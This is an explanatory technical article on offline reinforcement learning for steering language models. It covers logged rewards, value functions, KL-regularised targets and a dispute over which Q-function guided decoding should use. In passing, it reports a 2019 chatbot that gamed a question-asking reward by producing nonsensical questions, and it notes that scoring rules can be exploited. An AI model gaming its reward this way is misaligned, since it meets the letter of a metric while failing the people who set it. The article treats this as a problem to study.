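# Offline reinforcement learning for steering language model outputs

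## Learning from logged text with rewards

Offline reinforcement learning is a way to improve a language model's output using a fixed collection of texts, each with a number, called a *reward*, that rates how good it was. The reward may reflect whether readers voted a comment up, a program passed its tests, or a customer bought something at the end of a chat. An algorithm then uses the collection to estimate which wording leads to high rewards, and these estimates steer the model toward choosing such wording more often. The model doesn't generate any new text for training.

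In most reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, adjusts and acts again. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a setting without these trials, in which someone collects a dataset once, perhaps by an unknown method, and the program doesn't interact with the world until training is over. Dialogue is one of the paper's examples. Trials with live people are expensive, while records of people talking to human operators accumulate anyway.

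### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the procedure with the longer text. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the rule that supplies the probabilities is a *policy*, written $\pi$. The text so far, prompt included, is the *state* $s$, and the next token is the *action* $a$. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the probability of the whole response is the product of the separate choices:

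$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Once we specify how an action changes the state and when a reward arrives, the problem is a *Markov decision process*, meaning that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the usual version for a single response. Each action appends its token to the text. A special end token closes the response, after which nothing happens and no reward comes. The reward is zero at every step before the end token, which earns the score of the complete response.

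Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the draw of the tokens is the only random part of this process. A robot arm may slip, but the software always adds the chosen token to the text as intended. So for a single response, a learner can know exactly which state would follow any token, including tokens that appear nowhere in the data, but not what reward the resulting text would have earned.

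Some methods use a coarser description in which the whole response is one action and there are no intermediate states. *From r to Q* (2024) compares the two descriptions. The coarser one is simpler, but it can't represent where in a response an error occurred, such as at the fourth word.

While the model writes its own turn in a dialogue, each new token still extends the state deterministically. After the model emits an end-of-turn token, the other speaker's reply also joins the state, and nobody can compute that reply in advance. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, treat dialogue as only partially observable because the reply depends on things the transcript does not contain, such as the speaker's state of mind. In practice, this affects only the last token of each turn. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues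 (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on logged conversations. To value the last token of a chatbot's turn, they appended the logged human reply and used the estimated value at the start of the chatbot's next turn. The log contains one reply to the utterance the chatbot produced and no replies to others it might have produced.

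Dialogue methods sometimes treat a whole utterance as one action. *ArCHer* (2024) shows that a policy that writes token by token has the same values whether its actions are defined as tokens or utterances, provided the token-level process spans all the turns and gives rewards at the end of each utterance. Actions below are tokens unless stated otherwise.

### What the logs contain

A record needs a prompt, a response and a reward. Here are four invented records from a shop's chat system, where customers could press a thumbs-up button. The last column holds a second reward, which is the original reward minus 2 if the response contains the word "sorry". The shop might compute this years later, after deciding that its replies apologise too much.

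| Prompt | Response | Thumbs-up | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| My parcel is late. | Sorry about that. It should arrive on Friday. | 1 | −1 |
| My parcel is late. | Parcels are sometimes late. | 0 | 0 |
| Can I return a lamp? | Yes, within 30 days, with the receipt. | 1 | 1 |
| Can I return a lamp? | Sorry, I only know about parcels. | 0 | −2 |

The *behaviour policy*, $\mu$, is whatever wrote the logged responses. It could be a person, an old chatbot, or an undocumented mixture. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model we want to steer, and it need not resemble $\mu$.

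Many alignment methods use preference pairs instead of this format. Each record holds two responses to one prompt and a judgement of which is better. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) argues that pairs are scarce because they mostly come from paid raters, whereas ordinary users leave single ratings in large numbers. That holds only where users actually leave ratings. In the chatbot study by Jaques and colleagues, participants were told to vote on individual utterances but still voted too rarely to give a useful training signal. A model trained on the votes scored 13.0 on the sum of five seven-point human ratings, against 15.4 for one trained on the sentiment of people's replies.

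Votes are only one source of reward. Snell and colleagues scored 4 million Reddit comments in two ways. One reward gave +10 to a comment with positive votes and 0 otherwise. The other used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and gave 0 to comments classified as harmless, −5 to moderately toxic ones and −10 to toxic ones. For computer code, a test suite is the natural way to assign rewards. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) took 8,321 Python programs submitted to 609 programming problems and converted the recorded outcomes into rewards of +1 for passing all tests, −0.1 for failing some, −0.5 for crashing or running out of time, and −1 for not compiling. The researchers chose the intermediate values, judging a program that runs but fails some tests to be only slightly worse than neutral and much better than one that does not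 compile. Language models can also score text, as can a separate *reward model* trained to predict human preferences.

A reward can also measure whether a task succeeded. In the Visual Dialogue task that Snell and colleagues used, a model asks questions about a picture it cannot see. The model loses 1 point per turn until the answers make the picture easy enough to identify, which ends the game. This scheme falls between a single score at the end of a text and a reward for every step. For mathematics, researchers have gone further by having people grade each line of reasoning. Yang and colleagues cite the PRM800K dataset as the first large effort of this kind. Step-by-step rewards show where a solution failed, but they cost much more to collect, and each additional scoring rule is another one the model can exploit.

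Logged dialogues can be reused for a new task by relabelling them with a new reward. Snell and colleagues relabelled the Visual Dialogue data twice. The first new reward subtracted 2 whenever the other speaker's answer was exactly "yes" or "no". The second subtracted 2 if the answer contained any string from a hand-made list that included "maybe", "looks" and "no". Taken literally, the second rule also penalises answers containing words such as "snow", which includes the string "no". A model that imitated the logged questions scored −5.25 under the original reward, −10.85 under the first relabelling and −15.16 under the second. Jaques and colleagues also computed rewards from their logs. They counted the laughs, the words typed and the length of the conversation, and trained a separate chatbot using each count as the reward.

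### Values, advantages and the Bellman equation

A reward at the end of a text does not settle how good its first word was. Value functions are the tool for this. The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step on:

$$G_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r(s_k,a_k).$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks distant rewards. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all current training of language models sets it to 1, which is harmless because responses end. Snell and colleagues used 0.99, and at that setting a reward 100 tokens away counts for about 37% of its face value. The formulas below take $\gamma=1$, as *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) does in its definitions:

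$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid \text{from } s \text{ follow } \pi\big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid \text{from } s \text{ choose } a,\text{ then follow } \pi\big],\qquad A^\pi=Q^\pi-V^\pi.$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the average return when policy $\pi$ continues from state $s$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return when the next token is $a$ and $\pi$ continues from there. The *advantage* $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is how much better the average return is when the next token is $a$ than when $\pi$ chooses it.

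The *Bellman equation* ties the value of one state to the value of the next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s')\big],\qquad V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the value after the end of the text is zero. For a single response there is only one possible $s'$, so the expectation does nothing. In a dialogue it averages over the replies that might follow an end-of-turn token.

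Suppose people were asked to describe a soup in two words, and readers scored the descriptions out of 10. Each word is one token, and an end token comes third. Half of the logged descriptions begin with "Pleasantly", of which 75% continue with "warm" (score 6) and 25% with "wet" (score 2). The other half begin with "Surprisingly", of which 20% continue with "smoky" (score 10) and 80% with "cold" (score 0).

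The calculation runs backwards. The end token after "Surprisingly smoky" earns 10, so the state just before it has value 10, and "Surprisingly cold" has value 0. One step earlier,

$$V^\mu(\text{Surprisingly})=0.2\times 10+0.8\times 0=2,\qquad V^\mu(\text{Pleasantly})=0.75\times 6+0.25\times 2=5.$$

The first word has no reward of its own, so these values are also the $Q$-values of the two opening words. The value of the prompt is $0.5\times5+0.5\times2=3.5$. "Pleasantly" therefore has an advantage of +1.5, and "Surprisingly" has an advantage of −1.5.

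All of this assumes that the policy that produced the log also finishes the sentence. If the best available word always comes next instead, an opening word's value is the maximum over second words rather than the average. "Pleasantly" is then worth 6 and "Surprisingly" is worth 10, so their ranking flips. A value is therefore meaningless unless we specify which policy continues the text, and much of the disagreement between offline methods is about which policy that should be.

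An algorithm can learn such values from data in two basic ways. It can average the returns that followed each state in the log, or it can *bootstrap*, which means training the estimate for one state towards the reward plus the model's own estimate for the next state. Bootstrapping can combine pieces of different texts, but any error in one estimate carries over to the estimates for earlier states.

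The last definition concerns how far a steered model has moved from where it started. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures this:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when $\pi$ gives some probability to a text that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ could never produce. Suppose the reference model matches the soup log, and the steered model differs only in opening with "Pleasantly" 80% of the time instead of 50%. The expected score rises from 3.5 to 4.4, and the divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.5)\approx0.19$. Many methods maximise the expected reward minus $\eta$ times the divergence, where the *KL weight* $\eta$ sets how strongly divergence is penalised. At $\eta=1$, this objective is about 4.21 for the steered model,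 compared with 3.5 for the reference model.

### Imitation, online learning and offline learning

The simplest way to learn from logged text is to copy it. *Supervised fine-tuning* ignores the rewards and adjusts a model's weights to make each logged token more probable, given the text before it. A model that copied the soup log perfectly would score 3.5 on average, the same as the people in the log. An obvious improvement is to remove the low-scoring texts before training, which is surprisingly hard to beat on some tasks.

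*Online* reinforcement learning does not use the log. The model writes responses, the algorithm uses their scores to update the weights, and the updated model writes new responses. If an update favors responses that don't earn reward, the scores on the next batch can reveal the mistake. Yang and colleagues find that reinforcement learning on language models is now overwhelmingly online, with each response used for a few updates and then discarded. Where a program can check the answers, generating and scoring new responses mainly takes computing time. For dialogue, Snell and colleagues argue that online training requires either paying a great many people to talk to a half-trained model or building a simulator of human replies, which may not be feasible in rich domains.

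Offline reinforcement learning trains on fixed data, as fine-tuning does, but seeks higher reward, as online learning does. In the soup example, it could learn to write "Surprisingly smoky", although only one logged description in ten has those words. Anand and colleagues recently trained six models this way, without having them generate any programs during training. They sorted their human-written programs into groups of four for the same problem, compared each program's reward with the average of the other three, and made the better programs more probable and the worse ones less so. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, took 35 minutes on one GPU to make ten passes over the data, and its success rate on simple Python problems rose by 48% at its peak. The gain was 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, and one small model from another family did not improve.

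In the same study, the smallest model's performance peaked after four training passes. By the seventh, it solved no problems, and similar collapses occurred in every model family.

### Why a fixed log is hard to learn from

Any policy that outperforms the behavior in the log must sometimes make choices that the log's writers rarely or never made. Levine and colleagues frame the difficulty as answering "what if" questions, in which the learner uses data about the choices people made to estimate what would have happened after a different choice. They call the underlying problem *distributional shift*. The learner's estimates come from one distribution of texts, and the improved policy relies on them for another.

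Maximisation makes this worse. Suppose a value network for the soup task also has to rate "Gloriously" as an opening word, which nobody in the log ever used. An estimate of 4 would be harmless, but if the estimate happens to be 12, a policy that picks the highest value will open every description with "Gloriously", and nothing in the data can correct it. A realistic vocabulary has thousands of such words, and the one with the highest estimate is probably overestimated. If 20,000 words have equal true value and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error will be about 4 on average.

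Overestimating the value of an untested action is useful in online learning. As Jaques and colleagues explain, the inflated estimate leads the learner to try the action, and the lower-than-expected reward then brings the estimate down. An offline learner cannot try the action, so nothing corrects the estimate, and the learner keeps favoring the actions for which it has the least data.

Their own experiment illustrates this in text, using a vocabulary of 20,000 words and 14,232 logged exchanges from more than 40 earlier chatbots. A chatbot trained by plain Q-learning, which trains towards the highest estimated next value, produced lines such as "where did you say to me?" and filled every turn to the maximum of 30 tokens. This happened partly because the reward included points for asking questions, which the chatbot collected without asking anything sensible, and partly because nothing kept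 its language close to that of the pretrained model. Adding a penalty on the KL divergence from the pretrained model raised the sum of the human ratings from 11.9 to as much as 14.7, but did not lift the quality ratings above the pretrained model's. These were small recurrent networks from 2019, far weaker than current models, but the mechanism does not depend on size.

Errors can also compound in long texts, because each odd token makes the rest of the text a little less like anything in the log. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result about imitation learning, where the problem arises even though every logged state comes with the correct action. If the learner errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ on states from the log, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\varepsilon$. If it can collect corrections on the states it reaches itself, the bound grows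 as $H\varepsilon$. For 100 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring a constant. These are worst cases, and a pretrained language model often recovers from an odd word, but the difference shows why it matters who wrote the training text.

The shift is larger when the logged text is less like what the model would write. Anand and colleagues expected their method to work because code models have read so much human code that human submissions should look like something the model could have written. CodeLlama was the one 7-billion-parameter model that still performed poorly after training, and they guess, reasonably, that its pretraining data matched the submissions less well.

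Researchers use the word "offline" loosely. Some mean logs that other people or other systems made, as in the studies above. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) includes fixed responses from stronger models in the term. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) defines the offline case as a fixed log from the starting model. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), the model writes one batch of solutions and a checker keeps the correct ones. The paper calls fine-tuning on those "a form of offline reinforcement learning".

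*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that this usage conflates: whether the dataset stays fixed (offline or online) and whether the training texts come from the current model or another source (on-policy or off-policy). A fixed batch that the model has just written is offline but, for the first update, also on-policy. There is hardly any distribution shift to overcome at that point, so success with such a batch is weak evidence that a method will work on ten years of chat logs written by others.

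### New weights or a guide

Once an algorithm has learned from the log which tokens lead to high reward, it can store the result in one of two places, the first being the model's own weights. Anand and colleagues did this, as did Richemond and colleagues, who also trained a value function but used it only to help train the model. The result is an ordinary language model that needs no extra compute to run. Training fixes how strongly the reward influences its output.

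The other is a separate value function that sits beside an unchanged model and adjusts its probabilities at each token. Snell and colleagues used this arrangement for Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), whose rule in the present notation is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\eta}\right),$$

with a reference model that they had first fine-tuned to imitate the log. Applied to the soup with the values of the people who wrote the log, the rule raises the probability of "Pleasantly" from 50% to 73% at $\eta=3$ and to 88% at $\eta=1.5$, and changing $\eta$ requires no retraining. The price is a second network that has to run for every token. Nor does the rule itself determine which values to use. With the values that assume the best second word, the same formula at $\eta=3$ gives "Surprisingly" a probability of 79%.

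## Which policy the training aims for: unconstrained and constrained targets

In the soup example, the same formula favoured "Pleasantly" or "Surprisingly" depending on which values went into it. The choice of values fixes the policy that training approaches, even with unlimited data. Work on language models uses four such targets:

- The *unconstrained optimum* always takes the token with the highest value.
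- The *support-constrained optimum* does the same, but only among tokens that the behaviour policy could have written.
- *One-step improvement* reweights the reference model's probabilities using the values of its own continuations.
- The *KL-regularised optimum* reweights them too, but its values allow for the reweighting of later tokens and for what that costs in divergence.

A small example shows how the targets differ. A response begins with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. A response that begins with A always gets a reward of 0.6. B is followed by either "good", which gets a reward of 1, or "bad", which gets 0, and the two are equally likely under the reference model. Suppose that the logged responses also came from the reference model, and that $\eta=0.25$. The reference model's average reward is 0.55.

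### Always taking the best token

The unconstrained optimum comes from the Bellman equation with a maximum in place of the average:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

B is now worth 1, because the best token always follows it, so the policy writes "B good" every time and earns 1.

Suppose a third token, "zebra", could also follow B. It never appears in the log and would earn 0, but the value network estimates its value at 1.4. As with "Gloriously" in the soup example, taking the maximum selects the overrated token, so the policy writes "B zebra" every time and earns nothing. B's estimated value also becomes 1.4, so the policy would choose B even if A were certain to earn 1.3.

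The support constraint is meant to prevent this. Snell and colleagues start from a version of the equation that takes the maximum only over tokens with $\mu(a'\mid s')>0$. This excludes "zebra", so B is worth 1 again and the policy writes "B good".

How much the constraint excludes depends on how we decide what the behaviour policy could have written. A language model computes its probabilities with a *softmax*, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every token gets some probability after every text. If we use a fitted language model as an estimate of $\mu$, the constraint therefore allows every token in the vocabulary, including "zebra". Snell and colleagues warn that their fitted model can leave some probability on extremely unlikely tokens, for which the learned values may be wrong.

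Allowing only the next tokens that follow each prefix in the log makes the constraint too strict. Most long prefixes occur only once, so each has only one logged next token to choose from, and a policy that follows the constraint literally just reproduces the log.

A usable constraint has to fall somewhere between the two. One option is to cut off improbable tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) interprets these methods as attempts to recover a conservative estimate of the distribution that produced the training text. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) gives a condition under which a cut-off enforces the support constraint. If the model never overstates a token's probability by more than $\tau$,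 any token it rates above $\tau$ has a true probability above zero. Tokens rated below $\tau$ can also have a true probability above zero, so the cut-off discards some legitimate rare words too.

Another option is to sample $M$ actions from a model of the behaviour policy and take the one with the highest estimated value, as *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* does (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021). A token with a probability of 0.001 has about a 2% chance of appearing in 20 draws and about a 63% chance in 1,000. Fewer draws therefore make the constraint stricter. Implicit Language Q-Learning instead uses a form of regression that approximates the maximum from logged tokens alone.

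### One step of improvement

Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe offline algorithms as alternating between estimating the current policy's values and using them to improve the policy. A one-step method does this once, starting from the policy that generated the data. A multi-step method repeats the process, so it must also estimate values for the improved policy, which generated none of the data.

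For a language model, the one-step target is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)}{\eta}\right).$$

Subtracting $V(s)$ in the exponent, as Implicit Language Q-Learning does, changes nothing here, because it scales every token's weight by the same factor.

A has a value of 0.6 and B of 0.5, so the probability of B falls from 0.5 to about 0.40. After B, the same rule gives "good" a probability of 0.98. The expected reward is 0.75, compared with 0.55 for the reference model.

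But B's value of 0.5 was based on an even chance of "bad", and the steered policy almost never writes "bad". B is worth 0.98 when this policy finishes the response. This is the reversal from the soup example. Snell and colleagues describe another case, in which the very best film reviews share the opening "The movie wasn't" with the bad ones, so a one-step method learns to avoid that opening.

One-step improvement still can't do worse than the reference model in expected reward if the values are exact. In every state, the rule moves probability towards tokens with above-average values under the reference model, so the average advantage of the new policy's next token, measured under the reference model, is never negative. By the standard *performance difference lemma*, the new policy's gain in expected reward over the reference model equals the expected sum of these advantages along the texts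 that the new policy writes.

Values are also easier to estimate accurately for the policy that wrote the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared one step of policy improvement with several on simulated robots, using the same KL penalty. On a hopping robot with data from a mediocre policy, one step scored 83.3 and several steps scored 53.0. They attribute the gap to errors in value estimates for policies unlike the one that made the data, and to repeated optimisation against those errors. On a running robot with data from random actions, however, one step scored 6.9 and several steps scored 13.7. They recommend multi-step methods when the dataset is large and covers the possible actions well. The results show that a less ambitious target can give a better policy, though the scores carry over to text loosely at best, because the robots have continuous actions and a physics simulator.

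### The KL-regularised optimum

The last target maximises reward minus the price of divergence over the whole response:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that the per-token divergences add up to the divergence between whole texts when there is no discounting. The objective is therefore the same as in the previous section, with the divergence split among the tokens.

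To find the best policy, start with a single state and suppose that each token has a fixed value $Q(a)$. Define

$$Z=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\eta},\qquad p^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\eta}}{Z}.$$

Taking logarithms of the second definition gives $Q(a)=\eta\ln Z+\eta\ln\big(p^*(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big)$. If we substitute this into the objective for an arbitrary distribution $p$, the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

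$$\sum_a p(a)\,Q(a)-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\eta\ln Z-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is $p=p^*$, which achieves a value of $\eta\ln Z$.

The rest is backward calculation. At the last token, $Q$ is just the reward. The quantity $\eta\ln Z$ is then what the preceding token can count on, and the same argument applies there. Repeating it back to the prompt gives the *soft Bellman equations*:

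$$Q^\eta(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V^\eta(s')\big],\qquad V^\eta(s)=\eta\ln\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^\eta(s,a)/\eta},$$

$$\pi^\eta(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^\eta(s,a)/\eta}.$$

$V^\eta$ is the *soft value*, the maximum, from a given state onward, of expected reward minus $\eta$ times the divergence. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives the equations for a reference policy that gives every action equal probability, and *PITA* (2025) gives the proof by induction for a general reference policy. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) proves that the optimal policy is unique. It also shows that if a dataset covers exactly the responses the reference model can produce, the function that best fits the soft Bellman equation on that data gives the optimal policy.

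In the example, the soft value after B is

$$0.25\ln\big(0.5\,e^{1/0.25}+0.5\,e^{0}\big)\approx0.83.$$

After B, the policy receives a reward of 0.98, but raising the probability of "good" from 50% to 98% creates a divergence of 0.60, which is penalized at 0.25 per unit. This penalty lowers B's value to 0.83. The alternative's value is 0.6, so B's probability rises to about 0.72.

| Policy | Probability of B | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward − η × KL |
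|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| One-step improvement | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| KL-regularised optimum | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Always "B good" | 1 | 1 | 1.39 | 0.65 |

The last row is the support-constrained optimum, and also the unconstrained optimum unless "zebra" replaces it. It earns the most reward but scores below one-step improvement when we penalize divergence. That lower score is a drawback only if we care about divergence.

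If the reference model gives "zebra" zero probability, both reweighting rules do too, because they multiply by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In that case, only the unconstrained target gives it any probability.

### Soft values from ordinary continuations

The soft Bellman equations seem to require bootstrapping, because each value depends on the next. For a single response, there is a way around this, because the expectation over $s'$ does nothing. Dividing by $\eta$ and exponentiating gives

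$$e^{V^\eta(s)/\eta}=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\eta}\,e^{V^\eta(s')/\eta}.$$

We can replace the last factor using the same equation for $s'$, and so on to the end of the text. What remains is an average over complete continuations by the reference model. With a single reward $r$ at the end,

$$Q^\eta(s,a)=\eta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\eta}\mid s,a\big].$$

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) base the method in *Q♯* on this formula, which they credit to earlier work. The formula is convenient because we can compute the optimal policy's soft values by letting the reference model finish texts and scoring the results, even if the optimal policy is nothing like the reference model.

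The formula also shows when the one-step target goes wrong. If $\eta$ is large compared with the spread of the rewards, the soft value is approximately the mean reward plus the variance divided by $2\eta$, while the one-step value is only the mean. After A the reward never varies, so both values are 0.6. After B it varies a lot, and a policy that can choose the later tokens can use that variation to get a higher reward.

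This is no longer true when the variation comes from someone else. Suppose B ends the model's turn, and the customer then answers "good" or "bad" with equal probability. No later choice by the model can affect the answer, so B is worth 0.5. The soft Bellman equations give this value because they average $V^\eta(s')$ over the replies before taking any exponential. The shortcut puts the customer's reply inside the exponential too, so it assigns B a value of 0.83 and chooses it 72% of the time. The expected reward is then 0.53, which is lower than the untouched reference model's 0.55.

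The error is worse when successes are rare. If one customer in a hundred rewards an opening with 2 and the rest reward it with 0, its average reward is 0.02, but the shortcut gives it a value of 0.86.

Levine attributes the mistake to assuming that the agent can change the environment's transition probabilities, with a penalty for moving them away from their true values. An agent that could do this would reasonably remove the bad outcomes of its risky actions. The remedy is to hold those probabilities fixed and optimise only the policy, which restores the ordinary expectation over next states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same diagnosis and calls the optimism an artefact of the inference method.

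The shortcut therefore works within one turn of a dialogue but not across turns. Ratings can also be noisy. If the same reply gets a thumbs-up from some customers and not from others, the formula must exponentiate the reply's average rating, because exponentiating each vote separately would again treat a random outcome as something the model can choose.

### Strong and weak guidance

As $\eta$ grows, the penalty for diverging from the reference model becomes so large that both reweighting rules return to that model. The soft values also approach the one-step values, so the choice between them makes little difference when guidance is weak. At $\eta=1$, the one-step rule gives B a probability of 0.475 and the KL-regularised optimum gives it 0.505.

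As $\eta$ approaches 0, the soft value becomes a hard maximum over everything the reference model can write, and the KL-regularised optimum writes "B good" every time. The one-step rule instead picks A, the token with the highest mean reward, and its expected reward falls to 0.6, from 0.75 at $\eta=0.25$. In this example, the one-step rule's expected reward peaks near $\eta=0.27$, and lowering $\eta$ further reduces it.

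As $\eta$ approaches 0, "zebra" also becomes likely again if the reference model gives it any probability. Suppose that probability is 0.001 after B, as it might be with a softmax, while "good" and "bad" share the rest equally. At $\eta=0.25$, both rules raise it to about 1%. At $\eta=0.1$ it reaches 10%, and at $\eta=0.05$ it reaches 86%. Even a token with a probability of one in a million would overtake "good" once $\eta$ fell below about 0.03. The KL penalty therefore protects less against wrong values as $\eta$ shrinks, and in the limit, the constrained target with a softmax reference model is no better protected than the unconstrained target.

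### The dispute over which Q-function to use

Several methods multiply a frozen model's probabilities by $\exp(Q/\eta)$, but their papers differ on what $Q$ should be. The notation makes this difference hard to see. A star usually marks an optimal value, but *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses $V^\star$ for the one-step value, which is the expected reward when the *reference model* finishes the text.

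Their objective applies to one token at a time. In the present notation, it maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

separately in each state. By the single-state argument above, the one-step rule solves this exactly, so their theorem is correct. The objective assumes, however, that the reference model takes over after the current token. At the next token the steered policy chooses again, and the assumption turns out to be false. Mudgal and colleagues remark that their formulation is more restrictive than the usual one over whole responses, although they compare methods by whole-response divergence.

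Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, make a stronger claim about the same one-step rule. Their method, VAS, starts from the whole-response problem of maximising expected reward while keeping the KL divergence below a limit, and they state that the rule solves this problem.

The proof starts soundly from the performance difference lemma, but then considers one time step in isolation and differentiates with respect to the probability of one token. That token also affects which states come later, and the derivative omits the gains the new policy makes there. In the example, the derivative includes the advantage of −0.05 from choosing B, but omits the 0.48 that the policy gains after B by choosing "good", at a divergence penalty of 0.15.

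The example refutes the general claim. The one-step policy earns 0.75 with a divergence of 0.26, while a KL-regularised optimum with $\eta$ of about 0.41 earns 0.79 with the same divergence.

Zhou and colleagues make the argument with a two-branch tree. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise gets 0, so the one-step values are 0.1 for left and 0.05 for right. As $\eta$ approaches 0, the one-step rule therefore always goes left and earns 0.1, while the KL-regularised optimum goes right and earns 1.

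They also argue that the one-step rule can end up further from the reference model. If $p_L$ and $p_R$ are the reference model's probabilities for the left and right branches, they give limiting divergences of $\ln(1/p_L)$ for the one-step rule and $\ln(1/p_R)$ for the optimum. The second figure should be larger by $\ln 20$, or about 3, because after going right the optimum also has to pick a continuation that the reference model chooses only 5% of the time. The one-step rule therefore has the larger divergence only if $p_L$ is less than a twentieth of $p_R$. This correction doesn't affect the result about reward.

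Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. Both compute an average over the reference model's continuations, but they put the exponential in different places:

$$\text{one-step: }\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}[r]/\eta\big),\qquad\text{KL-regularised: }\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r/\eta)\big].$$

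If we treat $\exp(r/\eta)$ as the reward, ordinary evaluation of the reference model gives exactly the right weights, without a further exponential. Suppose $r$ is the log-probability that a response is safe, an example from Mudgal and colleagues, and $\eta=1$. The right-hand rule then samples from the reference model conditional on the response being safe. The left-hand rule exponentiates an average log-probability, which a few very unsafe continuations can greatly lower.

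Other papers agree that the one-step value is inadequate but replace it with something else. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q\**, put the unconstrained $Q^*$ into the exponential. Their rule charges for divergence at the current token, but values the future as though divergence there were free. In practice they estimate this $Q^*$ from the continuations of a model that someone has already aligned, so the estimate isn't the unconstrained maximum either. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, define the value by the reward that the optimal KL-regularised policy earns, leaving out what it pays in divergence. In the A/B example, the four definitions give:

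| Value in the exponent | Used by | Value of B | Probability of B | Reward − η × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward when the reference model continues | Mudgal and colleagues; Han and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Highest possible reward | Chakraborty and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Reward earned by the KL-regularised optimum | Liu and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| The same, minus η times its later divergence | Zhou and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

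Implicit Language Q-Learning belongs near the second row. Han and colleagues describe it as learning values for the unconstrained problem. This is true in that its values include no KL penalty, but they do reflect its support constraint. At decoding time it uses those values to reweight a model, so the text comes from a different policy from the one whose values it learned.

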